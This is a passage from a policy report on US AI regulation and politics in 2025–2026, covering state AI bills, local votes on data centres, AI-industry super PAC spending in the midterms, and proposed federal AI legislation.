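| Texas, HB 149 | Republicans | Senate 31–0 | Favoured federal override | Signed June 2025, effective January 2026 |
| Utah, HB 286 | Republican | Unanimous in House committee | "Categorically opposed" | No final vote |
| Florida, SB 482 and SB 2D | Republicans | Senate 37–1 on the second bill | Lobbied the House speaker against it | House refused twice |
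| New York, RAISE Act | Democrats | Passed with some Republican support | Favoured federal override | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Democrat | Passed a legislature about three-quarters Democratic | Favoured federal override | Signed September 2025, effective January 2026 |

One party controlled both chambers and the governor's office in each of the five states when these bills came up, so none of the three laws needed votes from the other party. A lopsided vote can show that Democrats and Republicans agreed, but not that either party needed the other's votes.

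Texas's AI law comes closest to having real support from both sides, though its sponsor won that support by requiring less of companies. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, modelled his first draft on Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, but overhauled it after business and free-market groups objected, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. The final version bans AI systems "intended to encourage self-harm" or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). The ban would probably not apply to a company that carelessly releases a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm, because the company did not intend that result.

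Governor Greg Abbott's support was also conditional. When he signed the bill, he said he would tell state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress banned states from enforcing AI rules, GovTech reported. Texas stood to receive $3.3 billion for broadband.

In a March 2026 letter, 20 of the 31 Texas state senators, from both parties, urged US Senators Cruz and Cornyn to support a children's online safety bill with a "duty of care" (Mitchell (2026), *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and Texas's HB 149 puts no such general duty on AI companies.

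Utah and New York had similar AI safety bills. The Utah bill, from Doug Fiefia, the Republican former Google employee who had opposed the moratorium, would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported concerns. The news site PYMNTS compared it to New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and how they plan to reduce the risks. Fiefia's bill was modest. It capped penalties at $1 million, and his press release said that most AI companies had already promised such plans voluntarily.

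On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo calling the state's AI regulation bill "unfixable". It gave no legal argument and suggested no amendments. The House majority leader then had the bill set aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's worry about states legislating on national security. In reply, a group of parents who had lost children made the accountability argument against the president's staff instead of the companies. They said "unelected officials in DC" had "not earned the authority to kill it", as Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reported.

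The memo was surprising because Trump's December order had appeared to spare child-safety laws. But Fiefia's second bill, which would have required companion chatbots to remind children every hour that they were not talking to a human, cleared the Utah House while the first was stuck. Republican leaders in Utah said they opposed laws about how companies develop AI. Fiefia insisted that his first bill was not such a law, because it only required companies to disclose their plans. If most Republicans make the same distinction as Utah's leaders, they can most easily join Democrats on rules about a particular harm to children, because those rules leave companies free to decide how to build and test their models.

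In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's order. Democrats held about two-thirds of both chambers, so they could have passed it alone, and they had much less reason than Utah's Republicans to worry about offending Trump. The industry responded later, when a super PAC funded by AI investors spent money against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, in his race for Congress.

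Democrats also dominated the California legislature that passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Democratic control had not been enough in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Much of the industry had opposed that bill, but Anthropic supported SB 53. Legislators in both states could pass their laws without help from the populist right.

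Florida has the best example of an AI bill failing despite support from both left and right. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights", a bill on children's companion chatbots with fines of up to $50,000. Amy Kremer's supporters also demanded it. Only two senators, both Republicans, voted against it in the regular session, but House Speaker Daniel Perez would not take it up, and it died on 13 March. DeSantis called a special session, and the Senate passed the bill again on 28 April by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The House rejected it a second time.

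Perez argued that AI policy was a federal matter and that nobody needed "50 different proposals". *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill. It is hard to know how much that mattered, because Perez opposed most of what DeSantis wanted and the two chambers could barely agree on a budget. A state legislative leader who controls which bills reach the floor can block a bill alone, without the 41 senators needed to sustain a filibuster in the U.S. Senate.

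### How a building becomes a dispute over authority

A company that wants to build a data centre needs land, electricity, permission and usually water, and it often wants a tax break. Developers commonly approach local officials in private and ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. They have a legitimate reason, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. But residents may not hear of the project until officials have made up their minds.

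Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Wolcott, Indiana, learned that officials had approved a data centre 300 yards from their home. It would use more than four million gallons of water a day. The Snyders, "hard-core Republicans" who support Trump, sued and funded a campaign to unseat three officials. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Bart Snyder said of people with other politics (Mickle, in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*).

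The public helps pay for private data centres through tax breaks. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, said rural Texans had noticed that the officials closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers" (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

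In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents sought more control over how the city finances development such as data centres. Wisconsin cities can create tax increment districts, in which the extra property tax from a development pays for the roads and pipes that serve it before any goes to the general budget. A residents' group gathered signatures for a rule requiring voter approval of any such district worth more than $10 million. The measure passed in April 2026 by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

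Electricity costs are the most complicated grievance. A utility may need new power stations and transmission lines to serve a data centre, and a state commission decides how much of the cost households pay. In Georgia, voters elect the five commissioners. Democrats won two seats in 2025, after bills had become a major issue, and a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. Trump has proclaimed that technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy their data centres need, but state regulators set household rates.

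Zoning gives a town its clearest power to refuse a data centre. A council has no say over how OpenAI tests a model, but it can decline to rezone farmland for industrial use.

### Harwood, North Dakota

In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a small city near Fargo, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data centre. Residents had raised concerns about noise, water, electricity bills, traffic and the town's character. Mike Swartz, a critic, said the speed of the project had "blindsided" people. By March 2026 cranes were setting concrete panels in place.

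A group called Voices of Harwood could no longer stop the data centre, so it tried to change how the city would decide on the next one. Its proposed charter amendment would have required an independent review of technical information, more public disclosure, at least one hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment, saying that it would also apply to other businesses and that a city of Harwood's size could not afford it.

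The amendment lost by 325 votes to 105 on 3 November, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The headline overstates the result, because the amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital site and rejecting it did not approve another. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reported that supporters blamed the defeat on the campaign against them.

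Harwood's amendment was the only measure of its kind to fail that day, which weakens the case that the local votes were a revolt against company authority. The amendment was about who gets information and who has to justify a decision, which is very close to the accountability argument. But only 430 people voted, and the mayor's point about cost may have persuaded many of them.

### Maine's moratorium

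Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a council worked out how to regulate them. Melanie Sachs, the Democratic state representative who sponsored it, called it "pro-accountability", not anti-development. The legislature passed it on 14 April 2026.

Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it ten days later. She called a moratorium "appropriate" but wanted an exemption for a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, which she said would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override her, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed, and the Senate also fell short. Mills then created a version of the council by executive order (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature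 fails to override Mills’ veto*).

Mills and Sachs both based their arguments on the people affected. Mills cited support from the town of Jay, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. Sachs replied that a data centre could raise electricity bills for all 1.4 million Mainers, that nobody had given her committee proof of the promised benefits, and that Jay's officials had learned of the project only after she introduced her bill. If both were right about the facts, Jay wanted the jobs but the rest of Maine could share the costs, so the agency argument favours neither side.

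Democratic legislators supported LD 307 almost unanimously, and the override vote was mostly along party lines, Industrial Info reported. The bill was therefore not the work of a left-right coalition. Republican legislators argued for economic growth and national security. The partisan divide was less clear outside the legislature, where the conservative town of Dover-Foxcroft considered its own six-month ban in September.

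The moratorium may well return. Hannah Pingree, the Democrat who will succeed Mills, has called for a pause. In November, a day after the mill's owner applied for state permits, she said Jay should not be a "testing ground" (Valigra (2026), in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). Two Democratic legislators have announced a new bill, which would need only a simple majority if the governor supported it. In early December a state panel recommended removing several incentives that developers often seek, according to Shepherd (2026), in *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*.

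### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local contests that the election reference site Ballotpedia tracked. The measures differed considerably, as this breakdown from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
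| A partial ban, such as on large data centres | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| A non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| A non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
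| Permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force, and 28 were in Ohio or Illinois. The count also omits some votes, since it includes four measures in Maine, where O'Connor (2026), in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, found that eight towns approved bans. Two more measures in Arkansas and one in North Dakota were due for a vote in December.

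The places that voted were not representative of the country. Citizens rather than officials started more than half the measures, so votes tended to happen where people were already angry enough to collect signatures. Polls still suggest the anger is widespread. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that in October 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In Wisconsin, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*.

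Left and right worked together in some of these campaigns. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Its job was easier than drafting an AI bill because it was trying to block something, like the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. Local ballot measures also go directly to voters, so no legislative speaker can refuse to schedule a vote on them.

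### Whether these are votes about AI

A voter can reject a data centre because of its noise, water use and size without having an opinion on who should write the rules for AI models. In the polls on local data centres, opponents mostly cited electricity and water, which supports this reading. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

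Some measures are also written to cover more than data centres. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so a car factory could need one too.

Commentators have argued that people fight data centres because they have no direct way to oppose AI itself. Brookings calls the buildings a "proxy" for the public's view of the technology, and notes that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These figures indicate how strong the opposition is but don't establish its cause.

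Dover-Foxcroft is better evidence for the proxy theory. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* that the town was considering a ban even though a data centre was unlikely to come there. People who expect no noise must have some other reason for wanting a ban. It could be dislike of AI or distrust of the companies, but it could also be caution after watching what happened in Jay.

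A survey experiment could help to separate these motives. Researchers would describe the same data centre to everyone, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills, but tell some people that it would train AI models for OpenAI and others that it would store hospital records. If both groups objected equally, that would be evidence against the proxy theory.

The local campaigns are better evidence for the agency argument. Port Washington, Grove City and Janesville, Wisconsin, all voted to give residents the final say over certain large projects, and the Snyders were angry partly because nobody had asked them. They objected to companies and officials deciding the future of a town, which is a separate issue from company authority over AI policy. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity while leaving the companies to write the rules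 for their models.

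## Election spending by the AI industry and the 2026 midterms

Voters elected a new Congress on the same day that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. AI executives, investors and employees had tried to influence the congressional election through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans they supported in close races lost, and campaigners on the left said voters had punished the industry. The results are consistent with that claim, but also with AI money having made little difference in a very good year for Democrats.

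### Influence without changing a result

A super PAC can influence Congress without changing who wins, most simply by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. A representative in a safe seat does not need $150,000 of advertising, but she will probably remember who paid for it, and she may hope for more in a harder year.

Backing candidates in safe races also raises a super PAC's win rate, which makes the PAC look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

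A super PAC can also punish one opponent in view of other politicians. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs as successors to this model, in which an industry raises a huge fund, attacks candidates who want rules it opposes and gives to allies in both parties.

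The threat of an attack may be enough to influence a legislator. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan called this the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions in 2013, because most of the influence is out of sight. To take invented numbers, suppose a representative thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings a one-in-ten chance of an $8 million attack, and that such an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 15 points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her chance of re-election by 1.5 points on average. That is a small loss, but if hardly any of her voters choose a candidate because of AI, the bill wins her almost no votes to offset it. She sponsors a bill about something else instead, and the super PAC has influenced her without spending any money in her district.

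Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians" (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). That signal weakens if voters start to reward the politicians the industry attacks, or if someone else promises to pay for their defence.

### Leading the Future and Public First

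Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI networks, launched in August 2025. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission.

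Leading the Future says it wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The group also wants regulation to be light, and light federal rules with no state rules would leave companies in much the same position as the moratorium would have. "Euphemism" would be unfair if the group wanted a strict federal law to replace the state ones.

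Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First Action, the nonprofit that Carson and Stewart founded, is tied to three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, so support for the networks does not split strictly by company.

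Anthropic gave its $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action and, Sledge reports, barred the use of its donations on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic money spent on lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026.

Smaller groups were also involved. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, bought advertisements that promoted AI and warned against regulation by politicians such as Sanders. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, wants strict safety rules and opposes what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

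Some populists distrust both large super PAC networks. Ruwa Romman, a Georgia state representative who ran for governor, accused Anthropic of "advocating for itself" instead of the public, according to Axios' *AI's populist moment*. Early in the campaign, Axios found that none of the AI super PACs, including those backed by Anthropic, had aligned with populist candidates. *Public Citizen's Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* objects to all such committees because they put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate.

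The distrust follows from the objection to company authority, since a Congress full of Anthropic's allies would still mean that a few companies had chosen who writes the rules. Public First's supporters can reply that refusing Anthropic's money would have left Leading the Future unopposed, which is a serious point given that Leading the Future has $140 million. A good test of the Public First network's independence would be whether it supports candidates who want something Anthropic does not, such as the licences for evaluators that the FRONTIER Act would require and Anthropic's draft bill left out.

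### The New York primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 largely decided who would represent it. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress as well. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, by Sataua's count. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the network's spending at roughly $13 million, while Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, counted nearly $19 million from three AI super PACs. The larger figures include Larsen's group. The race drew more than $40 million in outside money from all sources, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

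Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35% to 39%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, came third with 11%.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it is doubtful that its spending caused it. Lasher had endorsements from Governor Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win anyway.

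Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who attacked Anthropic's draft bill, thinks Leading the Future's spending against Bores helped him. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also noticed that the network did not celebrate. Calvin wants this to be true, and candidates who start in single digits often rise once voters learn their names. Still, it is hard to explain how an Assembly member would have become nationally known, or attracted $15 million from Public First, if nobody had attacked him.

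For the same reason, one cannot estimate Leading the Future's effect by subtracting a few points from Bores's vote. Without its attacks, his supporters would probably have spent much less. The race would have been quieter, and he might have done better or much worse.

The network gained very little in policy terms. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He was rejecting company authority over policy, though he had himself benefited from $10 million in support from a billionaire.

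Bores told his supporters that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". Other state legislators who want to seek higher office might conclude that an AI bill brings $8 million of attacks, or that it brings $15 million of support and a national reputation. On the day of the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had stopped in Utah, won his race for the state senate after campaigning openly against AI super PAC money.

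### The South Carolina Senate race

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, and his sister, Darline Graham, was appointed to his seat. To keep it, she had to win a crowded Republican primary and then a runoff before facing Annie Andrews, a doctor and Democrat, in the general election.

American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to Sataua. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) put AI spending at nearly $4.1 million, including some on the runoff.

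Data centres were already an issue before Andrews took them up. In August, Portuondo (2026), in *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary*, found Republican outsiders using AI infrastructure to undercut their rivals. "We need to build data centers," Graham said in a debate that month. Andrews nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website called *Data Center Darline* (2026). The Andrews campaign also used the AI industry's spending against Graham, telling voters under the heading "Follow the money" how much a pro-AI super PAC had spent on her and naming Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the PAC's donors.

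Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024, a swing of about 22 points. The nickname may account for a good part of it.

But Democrats did about as well in other conservative states. *RE* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that recruits Democratic candidates, reports that its Senate candidates beat the 2024 result by 21.0 points in Kansas and 25.5 in Texas. White found only $81,000 of AI money supporting the Republican in Kansas and lists none in the Texas contest. The Bench was advertising its most successful recruits, so these swings are not average, but they show that a Democrat could gain more than 20 points without an opponent like "Data Center Darline".

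*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates level at 48%. Across the country, Democrats did a little more than four points better than public polling had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). Andrews's 4.4-point win is in line with that national pattern and needs no special explanation, although the attacks may have helped her draw level in the first place.

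Graham was also an inexperienced candidate who had never had to defend a Senate record. Raw Story, an outlet hostile to Republicans, described her in August as reeling from a debate performance (*Darline Graham fumbles again over $500K donation from politically toxic group*, 2026). She did not lack money, since an ordinary Republican super PAC put in another $5 million (CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*). Andrews herself told Rouhandeh that voters wanted lower costs, an end to the war and better healthcare, as well as a senator who would stand up to data centres.

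The best evidence that the attack worked is that Andrews repeated the nickname constantly and an outside group supporting Democrats paid to put it in an advertisement. Campaigns test their messages and drop the ones that fail, but they also keep messages that merely please their donors. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reports only that the candidates' positions on data centres hit close to home for some voters.

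### The record in competitive and safe seats

Molly White, whose newsletter tracks this spending, often gives a total of $250 million for the crypto and AI industries combined. Crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million of that across 100 seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), and AI super PACs spent the remaining $79 million or so. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives fund both Fairshake and Leading the Future, as Americans for Financial Reform points out. But the year's most expensive failure, the $64 million spent to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, was a crypto failure. White also combines the two industries in her finding that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

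AI super PACs spent most of their money before the end of summer. Sledge found that the two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores alone. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

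The table lists AI money alone in eleven notable general-election contests, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Contest | AI super PAC money | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), from American Mission and Building the Future | Andrews (D) |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Jackson (D) |
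| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Marshall (R) | Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts (R) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Forstag (D) |
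| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Evans (R), from Public First | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Figures (D) |

A Democrat won every contest in which one was a main candidate. The Nebraska challenger was an independent. Party alone would therefore have correctly predicted ten of the eleven results, while the network spending on a race would have been a poor predictor. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, supported three Republicans, and two of them lost. In Florida, voters re-elected the Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped over the Republican whom Public First had helped.

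The networks did better in primaries. In mid-April, a tracker run by Transformer showed that candidates backed by AI super PACs had won five of the six most expensive early contests to be decided. Spending probably has more effect in a primary, because fewer people vote and they can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates. The choice of races also affects these results. Kovacevich points out that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win.

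### Did voters punish AI money?

In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of the campaign group Make the Road Action argue that the technology industry's election spending backfired. Their canvassers knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors and heard about utility bills, lost jobs and surveillance from voters of both parties. They cite a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress. They also calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data-analysis company, lost their seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped Democrats.

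The Palantir figure sounds damning, but it needs a comparison. If most of those incumbents were Republicans in vulnerable seats, many would have lost without a cent from Palantir. The Bench counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points. Republicans also lost where no AI super PAC spent anything, among them Representatives Zach Nunn in Iowa and Mike Lawler in New York. (Citation Needed's *Elections* shows that both had received direct contributions from AI companies or their executives, so they are not a perfect comparison either.)

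Voters also cannot punish spending they don't know about. In a Politico survey of 2,035 adults, only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million as Polls Show Voter Distrust*. An opponent has to tell them, as Andrews did. Where nobody did, a voter might have seen a super PAC's advertisement about another subject without connecting it with AI.

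It is unclear how many voters chose a candidate because of AI. In June, the Democratic research firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The Journal's 56% seems hard to reconcile with that ranking, but the questions differ, and people can call data centres a key issue without putting them near the top of a long list. Concern may also have grown between June and November.

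Contests between members of the same party are more informative, because a swing to the Democrats cannot decide them. In Utah's Republican primary, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose a huge proposed data centre and beat a challenger who had made it a central issue. In California, by contrast, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive in what Llerena and Oshiro, quoting Punchbowl News, call an "AI proxy battle". Neither result proves much, because voters had plenty of other reasons to prefer one candidate.

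Leading the Future's autumn retreat is better evidence of what the industry believed. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Llerena and Oshiro say the network feared its help would hurt the candidates it supported. But it also had another reason to stay away, because it wants friends in both parties and spending heavily in the races that decide control of Congress risks making enemies.

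Each network has described the election results in its own favor. After the spring primaries, Leading the Future told Fox News that its "recent success" had allowed it to expand. By June, after Bores lost, it was promising to support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which is closer to the language of its critics. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It could cite Colorado, but its claim leaves out Bores's defeat and the defeats of Republicans it had supported. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

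He may have been right about elections but wrong about legislators. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor. As public opinion turned, he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Rouhandeh found that groups sceptical of AI still spent more against him than against anyone else. He lost to Brown. Given everything else in that race, his defeat cannot be attributed to the spending, but he had changed his position before voting began.

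### How to isolate an effect

Comparing television markets would help answer the question about voters. The economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti have compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a market boundary, whose residents are similar but see different numbers of political advertisements. A researcher could do the same in South Carolina, where some northern counties get their stations from Charlotte and the counties next to them get theirs from Columbia or Greenville. If Graham lost more ground since 2024 on the side where the "Data Center Darline" advertisements ran more often, and other campaign advertising was similar on both sides, the attack probably worked.

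The comparison would not show whether voters objected to the data centres or the donors, because Andrews attacked both at once. A randomised experiment could separate the two. Researchers would show one party's primary voters the same invented candidate, and independently vary her position on data centres and who paid for her advertisements: AI executives, estate agents or small donors. If her support fell when AI executives paid, whatever her position, voters would be punishing AI money in the strict sense.

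Measuring deterrence requires data on legislators, because election returns don't show which bills members were afraid to introduce. States hold their primaries at different times, from March to September. In any week of spring 2026, some House members had already won theirs and had less to fear from the super PAC Leading the Future, while others in equally safe seats still had months to wait. If those still awaiting primaries were slower to sponsor AI bills, and the gap closed once their primaries were over, fear of a super PAC would be the most likely reason.

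## Why the alliance has not passed a federal AI law

The threat of super PAC attacks may have deterred some members of Congress from supporting AI bills, but many others sponsored them. By late 2026 they had proposed mandatory testing, licensed auditors, a shutdown mechanism and a ban on superintelligence. None of these proposals had become law, and Newsweek reported in December that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were sitting in committee.

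Opponents of the moratorium only had to agree to stop it. To pass a law, the left and the right would need a coalition that agrees on one text and has the votes to enact it. That text has to name an enforcer, set penalties, and either override state laws or leave them alone.

### What the main bills would require

| Proposal | Main requirement | Enforcer | Heaviest penalty | State AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
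| Hawley–Blumenthal, September 2025 | Take part in federal testing before releasing a model | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Survive |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | Federal officials and state attorneys general | $1 million a day | Rules on developing models overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus licensed evaluators for the biggest developers | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | $10 million per violation per day, and prosecution | Some rules on catastrophic risk overridden permanently |
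| Lieu–Moran, July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day | Survive |
| Sanders–Casar plan, September 2026 | Build no superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until rules exist | New cabinet-level agency | 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company | No position announced |

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the oldest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The programme would study harms including damage to "healthy labor markets", which is unusual in a safety bill but fits what Hawley and Sanders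 both say about work.

The bill would require companies to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but it sets no passing mark, so a developer could receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. Hawley and Blumenthal left the standards for later. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include "potential nationalization" among its options for dealing with superintelligence. This order makes sense if Congress does not yet know enough to write standards, but it will not satisfy anyone who expects a dangerous model within the year.

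The contents list from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office shows that her own AI bill has an evaluation programme under the same section headings. So at least two of the four Republicans who led the Senate fight against the moratorium wanted compulsory testing.

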